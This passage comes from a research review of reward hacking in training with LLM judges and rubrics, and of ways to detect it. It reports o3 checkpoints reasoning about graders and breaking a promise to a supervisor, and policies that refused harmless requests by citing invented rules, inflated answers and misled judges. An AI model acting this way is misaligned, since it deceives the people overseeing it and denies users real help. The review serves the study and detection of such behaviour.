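The researchers then tested checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

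They also tested honesty with a scenario in which a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. With documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the preferences were reversed. For an earlier checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run.

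*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Training a model to reward-hack can also increase the grader gap. One version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had a gap of 86 points after this training, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 trained in a similar way.

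These results are good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect, because the trend comes from a single training run and its strength varied between tasks.

In December 2026, a participant in the AI safety course ARENA applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

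Neither study was designed to test training with a judge of open-ended responses. The replication describes both as studies of verifiable rewards, and the fictional grader in the o3 documents scores code. We therefore don't know whether training on a judge's scores for essays makes a policy more likely to reason about the judge.

A reward-seeking policy's exploits would be harder to predict. Exposure assumes that a policy finds an exploit by chance, at a rate the developer can measure beforehand. A reward-seeking policy could work out what the judge scores highly and produce it deliberately, even if the starting policy had almost never written anything like it.

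## Whether judges that reason first are harder to exploit

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring might notice when an essay claims to be thorough but isn't. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the Meta and Yale study whose training loop appears above, tested whether such judges are harder to exploit. The researchers read the responses of a top-scoring policy and found that it had learned to refuse requests and mislead the judge. Until then, reasoning judges had seemed far better than judges that don't reason first.

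### The experiment

The design follows Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization, with a strong model as the reference judge in place of human labellers. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning effort, partly because its reasoning is visible, so smaller judges can learn from it. It graded responses to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.

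The researchers then trained Qwen3 models as judges. The direct-scoring judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the grade. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, trained in two stages. The first was distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one, here by reproducing both the reasoning and the grades of gpt-oss-120b. The second used GRPO with a reward based on squared error:

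reward = 1 − (judge's grade − reference grade)² / 81.

The largest possible error is 9 points, and 9² is 81, so the reward for a valid grade runs from 0 to 1. If the reference grade is 7, a judge that answers 7 gets 1, one that answers 5 gets about 0.95 and one that answers 2 gets about 0.69. An invalid grade gets −1.

The second stage, GRPO, mainly fixed formatting. It cut the share of malformed outputs, some of which repeated themselves without stopping, from 5% to 10% after distillation to less than 1%. Accuracy gained less, and the way GRPO calculates advantages may help explain why. Suppose that, out of eight judgements, three match the reference grade, three are one point off, one is two points off and one is malformed. The malformed judgement gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others all get between 0.32 and 0.40, so the update reinforces an exact grade only slightly more than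 one that is two points off.

Finally, the researchers trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on requests that the judges had not trained on. During training, the training judge and the reference judge graded the policies' responses to 1,000 further requests. If only the training judge's grades rose, the policy was probably exploiting that judge.

### Larger direct-scoring judges only delayed exploitation

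The policies exploited every direct-scoring judge. Most eventually got the top grade of 9 from the training judge, while their grades from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the reference grades peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

That judge was accurate on ordinary responses. Its agreement with the reference judge was 87.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

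Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern in school maths, where a program can check the answers. The judges estimated the probability that each solution was correct without seeing a reference answer. Under a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a small policy's solutions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In one accepted solution, from a run with a larger judge, the only error was in the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also rejects the assumption that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown tracks whether the answer is correct.

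Judge size mattered more in Wang's results. With the smallest policy, the rate at which a Qwen judge accepted wrong answers moved 98% of the way from its starting value to 100% when the judge had 1.5 billion parameters, 82% when it had 3 billion and 37% when it had 7 billion. But these figures come from steps 101 to 150, and the Meta and Yale runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, so the largest judge might also have failed if training had continued. Size was not the only factor, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ranged from 37% to 85% on the same measure.

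### What the reasoning judges rewarded

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept getting higher grades from the reference judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained with a direct-scoring judge of the same size, but their grades then declined.

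The two larger reasoning judges had solved the problem by the study's measure. The researchers then read about 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. When asked for something harmless, such as a short essay on habits that lead to success, the policy consistently refused, cited an invented rule that prohibited exactly that request, and added text that made the refusal look like a finished response that someone had already approved.

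Such a response is useless to a user, but gpt-oss-120b graded it highly. In the published judgement, the reference judge treats the invented rule as real and concludes that refusing was correct. Its reasoning is coherent but starts from a false premise supplied by the response being graded. More reasoning of this kind doesn't help unless the judge checks where the rule came from. The grading instructions also listed harmlessness as a criterion, so a refusal could sometimes deserve a high grade.

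After seeing misleading responses in early trials, the researchers had told the judges to look for them and clearly marked where each response began and ended. When they found the new exploit, they rewrote the instructions several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

With the direct-scoring judges, the fall in the reference judge's grades was a sign that something was wrong. The exploit the policy found with the reasoning judges also worked on the reference judge, so that check failed and the rising grades were not reliable evidence of improvement.

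The published examples come from Llama policies. The researchers say the two Qwen policies did not perform at the same level, which they attribute to differences between the starting models. It is therefore unclear how much of the Qwen policies' improvement was real.

### The exploit worked on other judges

The Llama policy also scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The exploit worked even though Arena-Hard uses different requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each response with one from another model. It was less effective on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and maths problems, where the policy scored 39.1%.

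A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on the creative writing section and 86.2% on the hard prompts section. It used a different trick, restating the request with extra requirements that its own response met and the competing response did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The policy's responses also included repeated praise of their own quality.

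Arena-Hard adjusts these scores for style. Without the adjustment, the second policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than any other model on the list. An 8-billion-parameter model that beats every frontier model in the comparison should raise suspicion, but a modest gain from cheating would attract less attention. The creative writing gains that Hu and colleagues reported for their small judge also come from Arena-Hard. Nothing suggests that their policies cheated, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

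A smaller case shows how an exploit can look like progress on a new test when the same judge grades both training and the test. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained Qwen3-4B to answer factual questions, using GPT-4o to compare each answer with the correct one. After about 400 steps, the policy's scores jumped on both its training task and SimpleQA, a separate set of questions that GPT-4o also graded. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer.

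The policy had learned to add headings, bullet points and invented background sections. When Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' responses similarly without changing the answers, their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The exploit appeared in only one of 16 training runs, and never again after Su switched to a much shorter grading prompt. Su did not test whether the new prompt was the reason.

In both studies, the judge's scores rose suddenly and late. A jump like this is a good reason to read the responses, but it doesn't prove cheating, because genuine learning can also be sudden.

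Exploits can also carry over to a judge that had no part in training. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes manipulative text that researchers optimised against a small open model and that usually worked on larger proprietary judges too.

### Which part of the training mattered

The Meta and Yale researchers changed one part of the judge's training at a time. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the reference judge on ordinary responses, and how the reference judge graded the policy during training.

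| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' grades from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-scoring, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Direct-scoring, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.1 | Showed similar exploitation |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 86.0 | Showed similar exploitation |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Showed more severe exploitation than with 200 tokens |
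| Reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the 982-token judge on average |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement did not predict whether policies would exploit a judge. The direct-scoring judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and the policies exploited it. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement but had opposite results.

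Distillation made that difference, since without it a judge that reasoned before scoring was about as exploitable as one that didn't. Using an ordinary Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, with no further training, didn't prevent exploitation either. It soon gave its policies higher grades, but the reference judge's grades for them improved little.

gpt-oss-120b wrote a separate rubric for each request. The rubrics contained useful information, since they raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. But the policies still exploited the trained judge that used them, so giving a judge the reference judge's criteria was evidently not a substitute for training it to imitate the reference judge's reasoning.

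To test the effect of reasoning length, the researchers distilled judges from gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. Policies reached high rewards fastest with the low-effort judge, and exploited it more severely than they did the medium-effort judge. Longer reasoning seems to help, but the comparison is confounded because the reference judge always graded at high effort, so the judge that reasoned longest also imitated it most closely. The low-effort judge also had less training data, about 125,000 examples instead of 164,000.

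Pairwise judging produced the same difference between the two kinds of judge. The 8-billion-parameter direct-scoring judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. The policy trained with the direct-scoring judge exploited it in a way that the reference judge detected. The policy trained with the reasoning judge beat GPT-4o's responses by misleading both that judge and the reference judge. Because pairwise training took much longer, the researchers tried it only with the Llama policy.

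### Shared blind spots

One explanation for these results is that a judge distilled from gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, inherits its weaknesses, so a policy trained against the distilled judge finds exploits that also work on the reference judge. A judge trained without distillation has different weaknesses, so the reference judge can still give low scores to responses that exploit them. This explanation fits the distillation result and would also explain why the rubrics didn't help, since a list of criteria gives little indication of which false claims a judge will accept.

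It can't be the whole explanation, because the exploits also worked on GPT-4.1, which the training judges did not learn from. Some weaknesses must be common to many language models.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, give direct evidence for both parts of this account. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. When they made the judges strict, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The training data contained only 12 correct answers of this kind, and one judge rejected 11 of them. On new questions, the Llama policy refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so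 it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

To check the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a copy of one judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting, the policy refused 5% of the capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted an answer at random, the policy mostly learned to repeat that answer for that one question.

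Policies trained on the majority vote of five judges still refused to answer for 85% and 95% of these capitals, although the judges came from different developers and none had trained on another's judgements for the experiment. A blind spot can therefore pass from judge to policy, and several judges can share it without distillation. But the judges' errors led these policies to refuse needlessly, not to deceive a judge, and the judges did not write out their reasoning.

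### Better reasons as a rival explanation

Distillation might instead help because it teaches the judge sounder reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone, its accuracy rose slightly but its reasons became less sound, the same pattern as in the STEP-GRM experiments. Across a handful of judges, the share of verdicts that were right for sound reasons correlated at 0.95 with the performance of policies trained using those judges, compared with 0.37 for accuracy.

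*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with people's reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini matched nearly 50% fewer of the human reasons. In one example, people preferred an advertisement partly because it kept to a character limit. The o3 model checked the limit, while o3-mini relied on a statement in the advertisement that the limit had been met. That mistake resembles gpt-oss-120b's acceptance of an invented rule. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual reward for a correct verdict by a score for the judge's reasons, the match with human reasons rose from 25% to 37%.

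Much of the evidence that sounder reasons produce better policies comes from benchmarks graded by language models, so it is weaker than it looks. When a policy was trained with the best 14-billion-parameter judge from Lai and colleagues, its Arena-Hard score rose from 26.5 to 60.2, but its scores on all five tests of maths, science, code and precise instruction-following fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard to measure the 7% gain they report in creative writing. Neither result implies cheating, but a policy can get a high Arena-Hard score without writing anything useful.

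A more specific problem with this explanation is that the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, seems to have given reasons that were hardly sounder than those of the untrained Qwen3-14B. On the benchmark where 40.0% of the Qwen model's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, the teacher's figure was 37.9%. Distillation therefore probably did not work mainly by improving the judges' reasons. Shared blind spots seem the better explanation for the reference judge's rising grades, although both effects could be present.

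To test whether shared blind spots are the main cause, researchers could distil one set of judges from gpt-oss-120b and another from an unrelated model, train policies with each set, and have both teachers and a group of people grade all the policies. If they are, each teacher should overrate the policies trained with its own students. The Meta and Yale researchers used only one reference judge and did not have people grade the policies systematically. They report Arena-Hard scores for only the two Llama policies trained with reasoning judges, so their results don't show whether exploits learned from the other judges would also have earned high scores from GPT-4.1.

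No direct replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025. A current frontier model might detect an invented rule immediately, but a policy trained against that model could find another exploit that the model misses.

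## Judge errors and incomplete criteria

A judge with a rubric can credit an essay for something the essay doesn't contain. It can also grade every criterion correctly and still favour the worse essay, because the rubric leaves out something important. A more accurate judge would give less false credit, but it would still make the errors caused by an incomplete rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured these failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that Gunjal and colleagues had also used, or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

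On the untrained model's responses, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were crediting criteria that the majority rejected. In science, it made this error on 19.8% of all criteria and the opposite error on 4.4%.

### How much of the new credit is false

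Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. These are the criteria the policy appears to have just learned to satisfy. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three reference judges reject the one with weight 3 and accept the others, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one reference judge accepts it, the rate is zero.

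With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new progress came from credit that no reference judge would have given. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

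The rise is more informative than the starting level. The policy writes a new response at each check, so some criteria switch from unmet to met by chance, and an error-prone judge produces many such switches even without learning. The rate could also rise simply because there were fewer real improvements, but the number of false credits grew too. Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for both the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the rise.

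The false credit also showed up on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9 at step 350 and ended at 31.6.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a single vote in favour clears a criterion, which is probably right but not certain. They compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 6,400 criterion-level labels. The reference judges and gpt-oss-120b all had macro-F1 scores between 79 and 81 out of 100, so some of the "false" credit in the gpt-oss-120b runs may be the reference judges' mistake.

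Unanimous mistakes by judges seem uncommon. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,458 criteria for research reports and coding sessions, then tested 18 models as judges. GPT-5.4 and newer versions of the other two reference judges were all fairly accurate, but their errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. If that holds for medical answers, all three judges will seldom wrongly reject the same criterion. It is more likely that one of them will wrongly accept a criterion and so hide a false credit.

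### Three recurring errors

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and summarized the cause of each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted these summaries into categories. Nearly all the errors fall into three categories of roughly equal size.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge marked it as met when the response satisfied only some of them. For example, a criterion might require that an essay on closing town centres to cars state the strongest objection and answer it. The essay mentions that shopkeepers fear losing customers but doesn't respond to that fear, and the judge still marks the criterion as met.

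In 35% of cases, the judge treated the response as stating something it didn't. For example, a criterion might require an essay to say that buses may still enter the centre. The essay says only that residents will have other ways to get there, and the judge assumes that these include buses.

In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted text that addressed the criterion's topic but not its specific claim. For example, a criterion might require an explanation of how disabled drivers would reach the shops, and the judge might accept a paragraph about benches for older pedestrians.

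GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in almost the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of grading with rubrics rather than weaknesses of one model. When Peng and colleagues checked judges against human labels, they also found that partial satisfaction was a main error, as was the opposite error of adding requirements that the rubric doesn't contain. But the low overlap they measured suggests that judges have the same kinds of mistakes in common more than the same individual mistakes. Even judging one criterion at a time can be hard. In *RubricEval* (2026), which tests this for instruction-following, GPT-4o was right on only 56% of the harder cases.

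In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on what a response contains. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, GPT-4o-mini kept 93.1% of the credits and GPT-5.4-mini kept 95.0%. The required content made some difference, but much less than it should have. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of that content in some responses, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

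In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response notes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

A false credit can turn a weak essay's advantage from negative to positive, as CHERRL's bonus for self-praise did. It can also hide a real difference between essays. Suppose four essays all take a clear position and invent nothing, but only two respond to the strongest objection. If the judge wrongly credits a third with doing so, all three get the same score and an advantage of +0.58. Training then doesn't favor the two good essays over the one that skipped the objection.

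*Chasing the Tail* (2025) advises splitting any criterion that joins two requirements with "and", which might prevent some of the partial-credit errors. But a weighted sum then gives points for meeting the easier requirement alone. An essay would earn points for stating an objection without answering it, even with a judge that graded every criterion correctly.

### When correct grading favours the worse response

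The same three-criterion rubric can give a worse essay the higher score even when the judge grades every criterion correctly. An essay that takes a clear position, responds to the strongest objection and presents an invented statistic as fact scores (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8. An essay that takes a clear position, skips the objection and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If a group contained only these two essays, GRPO would reinforce the one with the invented statistic.

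This happens because responding to the objection earns 3 points, while the invented statistic loses only 2. The criterion for invented statistics is also yes-or-no, so ten of them lose no more points than one. If the rubric didn't mention invented statistics at all, the scores would be 1 (8/8) and about 0.63 (5/8). *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this defect "missing criteria," meaning that the request implies a requirement a grader could check, but no criterion covers it.

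To look for this problem in practice, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge. The three reference judges compared its responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the same judges reached both verdicts, weak grading can't be the main explanation.

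Without the rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better training judge reduced the decline in overall quality but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, GPT-5.4's quality ratings fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Some of the decline that looks like a fault of the rubric therefore came from the judge giving false credit, at least in the runs with the weaker judge.

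### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the response to avoid errors or other faults carried 8.6%. On average, a response with every listed fault would therefore lose less than a tenth of the available reward.

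During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The inclusion criteria account for practically all of the 13.5-point increase in the total score when each type is weighted by its share of the rubric. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. They are among the easiest things to add, because the same sentence fits almost any medical answer.

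The responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its response tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a larger share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable.

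Some of the imbalance comes from how developers ask for rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' prompt for their rubric-writing models allowed weights of up to 5 for desired content but only −1 or −2 for pitfalls. Their training runs used fixed category weights that weighted pitfalls more heavily. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on including desired content and 22.5% on avoiding faults.

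*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* quotes a reply from a policy trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria. The user wrote only "My baby has a fever", and the policy answered with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for this case, one of which requires that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

### Bias in judges without a rubric

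The reliability of the 78.4% figure depends on the judges' verdicts without a rubric, and their instructions favour short answers. Before giving an overall score, the judges rated five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, whose definitions both mention padding. They were also told to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness uses the number of false claims rather than their share, so a longer response with the same error rate gets a lower rating.

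The wording of the judge's instructions can decide the outcome. *Eat Your Precision* trained several medical policies and compared each with its starting model, using the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues. One policy, whose responses were nearly three times as long as the starting model's, won 20.7% of these comparisons. With instructions from the work on OnlineRubrics, the same policy won 88.6%. The paper doesn't give results under the OnlineRubrics instructions for a policy trained on an ordinary weighted rubric, so it's unclear whether the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found would hold under them.

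The result of a comparison can also depend on the choice of judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared a science policy with its starting model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 1.2% of decided cases, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%.

Judges without a rubric may also overlook what a short answer leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked judges to score them against a transcript of the consultation. Depending on the judge's design, judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked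 for each one in the note, which is close to what a judge does with a rubric.

This bias would favour the shorter responses of an untrained model. It probably had less effect on the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, because their judges saw both responses together and could notice from the longer one what the shorter one had left out. Those judges rated the trained model as more complete but gave more weight to its other qualities.

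How much to penalize longer answers is partly a choice. On HealthBench, the trained medical policy gained 9.6 points while its average answer grew by about 1,400 characters. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes a length adjustment that subtracts 7.84 points per thousand extra characters on the hard part of HealthBench and 2.94 on a version for professionals. The higher rate would put the policy about a point below its starting score, while the lower rate would still leave it more than five points above.

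The reversal was also much weaker with HealthBench's own prompts and criteria. Among prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner, the reference judges preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the starting model on 57% without it. The exact size of the effect in the main experiment is therefore not very reliable. Its direction in medicine is better supported, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar decline on physicians' criteria.

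### What causes the decline

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on the cause is correlational. Inclusion criteria had most of the weight, the policy learned to meet them, and its responses became longer and worse, but the researchers did not run an experiment that varied the balance of criteria. They also trained only one policy in each condition.

*Eat Your Precision* later ran such experiments on the same medical prompts and rubrics. A policy trained with the ordinary weighted rubric won 3.1% of comparisons with its starting model on these original prompts and 7.1% on HealthBench. Raising the weights of the criteria about faults increased the first win rate only to 8.5% and lowered the second to 6.3%. Adding two general criteria, that every part of the response is necessary and that every claim is correct, also helped little on the original prompts (4.3%) but somewhat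 more on HealthBench (18.5%).

The general criteria may have been so weak because nearly every long response contains at least one unnecessary sentence. If all 16 responses in a group fail a criterion that forbids unnecessary sentences, that criterion gives GRPO no training signal, even if one response has two such sentences and another has fifty.

Training worked far better when the reward combined the usual rubric score with the share of sentences in the response that were both necessary and correct. The resulting policy won 68.0% of comparisons on the original prompts and 74.1% on HealthBench, and its responses averaged about 3,500 characters instead of 9,200. It met slightly fewer of the rubric's criteria, 32.5% compared with 35.7%. The comparison favors this policy because the judges were instructed to look for nearly the same qualities that its reward measures, but it also won more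 than 80% of comparisons under the alternative instructions.

These results support the general claim that the reward did not penalize unnecessary and incorrect content. They are evidence against the narrower claim that developers only need to give more weight to the faults already listed.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss to the weighted sum instead, because combining the same medical criteria differently recovered part of it. Its most useful evidence comes from edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need changed the reward by only 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the change from paraphrasing an answer. Both problems were probably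 present, since missing criteria could explain the result for the needless test and the weighted sum could explain the result for the deleted advice.

Neither explains the results for writing. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, almost as much as in medicine (22.7), yet judges without a rubric strongly preferred the trained policy's writing. The paper suggests that a policy may work extra material into a piece of writing but append it to a medical answer. Readers and judges may also want more from a story or an essay, whereas a worried parent needs one clear instruction.

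## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

False credit and incomplete criteria both raise the training judge's scores, so a developer who watches only those scores will see what looks like steady progress. Detecting the problem requires other evidence about the responses, and fixing it usually requires changing the reward.

### Grading with a reference judge

The most direct check is to have a reference judge grade the policy's responses at regular intervals. In its main runs, *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses to prompts from a separate benchmark. For medicine, these were 1,000 prompts from the difficult part of HealthBench.

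Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. These opposite trends are a more reliable sign of reward hacking than a gap alone. A gap can arise because one judge is stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises.

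The researchers didn't use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the training judge because it costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Periodic grading is affordable because 1,000 responses every 20 steps averages 50 per step. The main weakness of periodic grading is that an exploit can work on both judges, as happened with the distilled reasoning judges in the Meta and Yale study. A panel of judges from different developers reduces this risk but costs more. To measure the exploitation rate, Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models grade responses to 300 prompts at every check.

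### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised the self-internalization gap, a check that needs no outside judge. It compares the policy's probabilities with and without the rubric in its instructions.

For each of 300 prompts, they add the rubric to the policy's instructions and sample ten responses. A program then has the same policy assign a probability to each response twice, once with the rubric and once with only the prompt. The gap is

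average log probability per token (prompt only) − average log probability per token (prompt and rubric),

averaged over all the responses. Suppose the two averages are −1.2 and −0.9. The gap is then −0.3, which means that a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it, since e^(−0.3) is about 0.74. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote these responses with the rubric in its instructions. If it moves toward zero, the policy has learned to write without the rubric roughly what it would write with it.

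In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reward from the reference judges at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap stopped improving partway through training when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but kept moving toward zero until the end with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. This may be because tricks that work only on a weak judge don't bring the policy closer to the responses it would write when trying openly to meet the criteria.

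The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, since any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint and so gave no reason to stop earlier. But 100 steps is a wide margin, given that the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini had already begun to decline on HealthBench between steps 200 and 450. Each setting also had only one run, although policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

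The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap improved until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. The gap had improved because the policy moved toward responses that fit an incomplete rubric.

### An agent that reads the training logs

A third approach is to look for changes in the responses themselves. Wang and colleagues built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had exploited an added bias. The agent receives each response with its training step, prompt, rubric and score, but not the clean score or the feature that earned the bonus.

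The agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the logs, compares early and late responses and proposes a recurring pattern that might be earning extra reward. It measures how often the pattern appears, narrows down when it began to spread and examines high-scoring examples. If the evidence supports no explanation, the agent raises no alert. Otherwise it reports the step at which exploitation began and the evidence for it.

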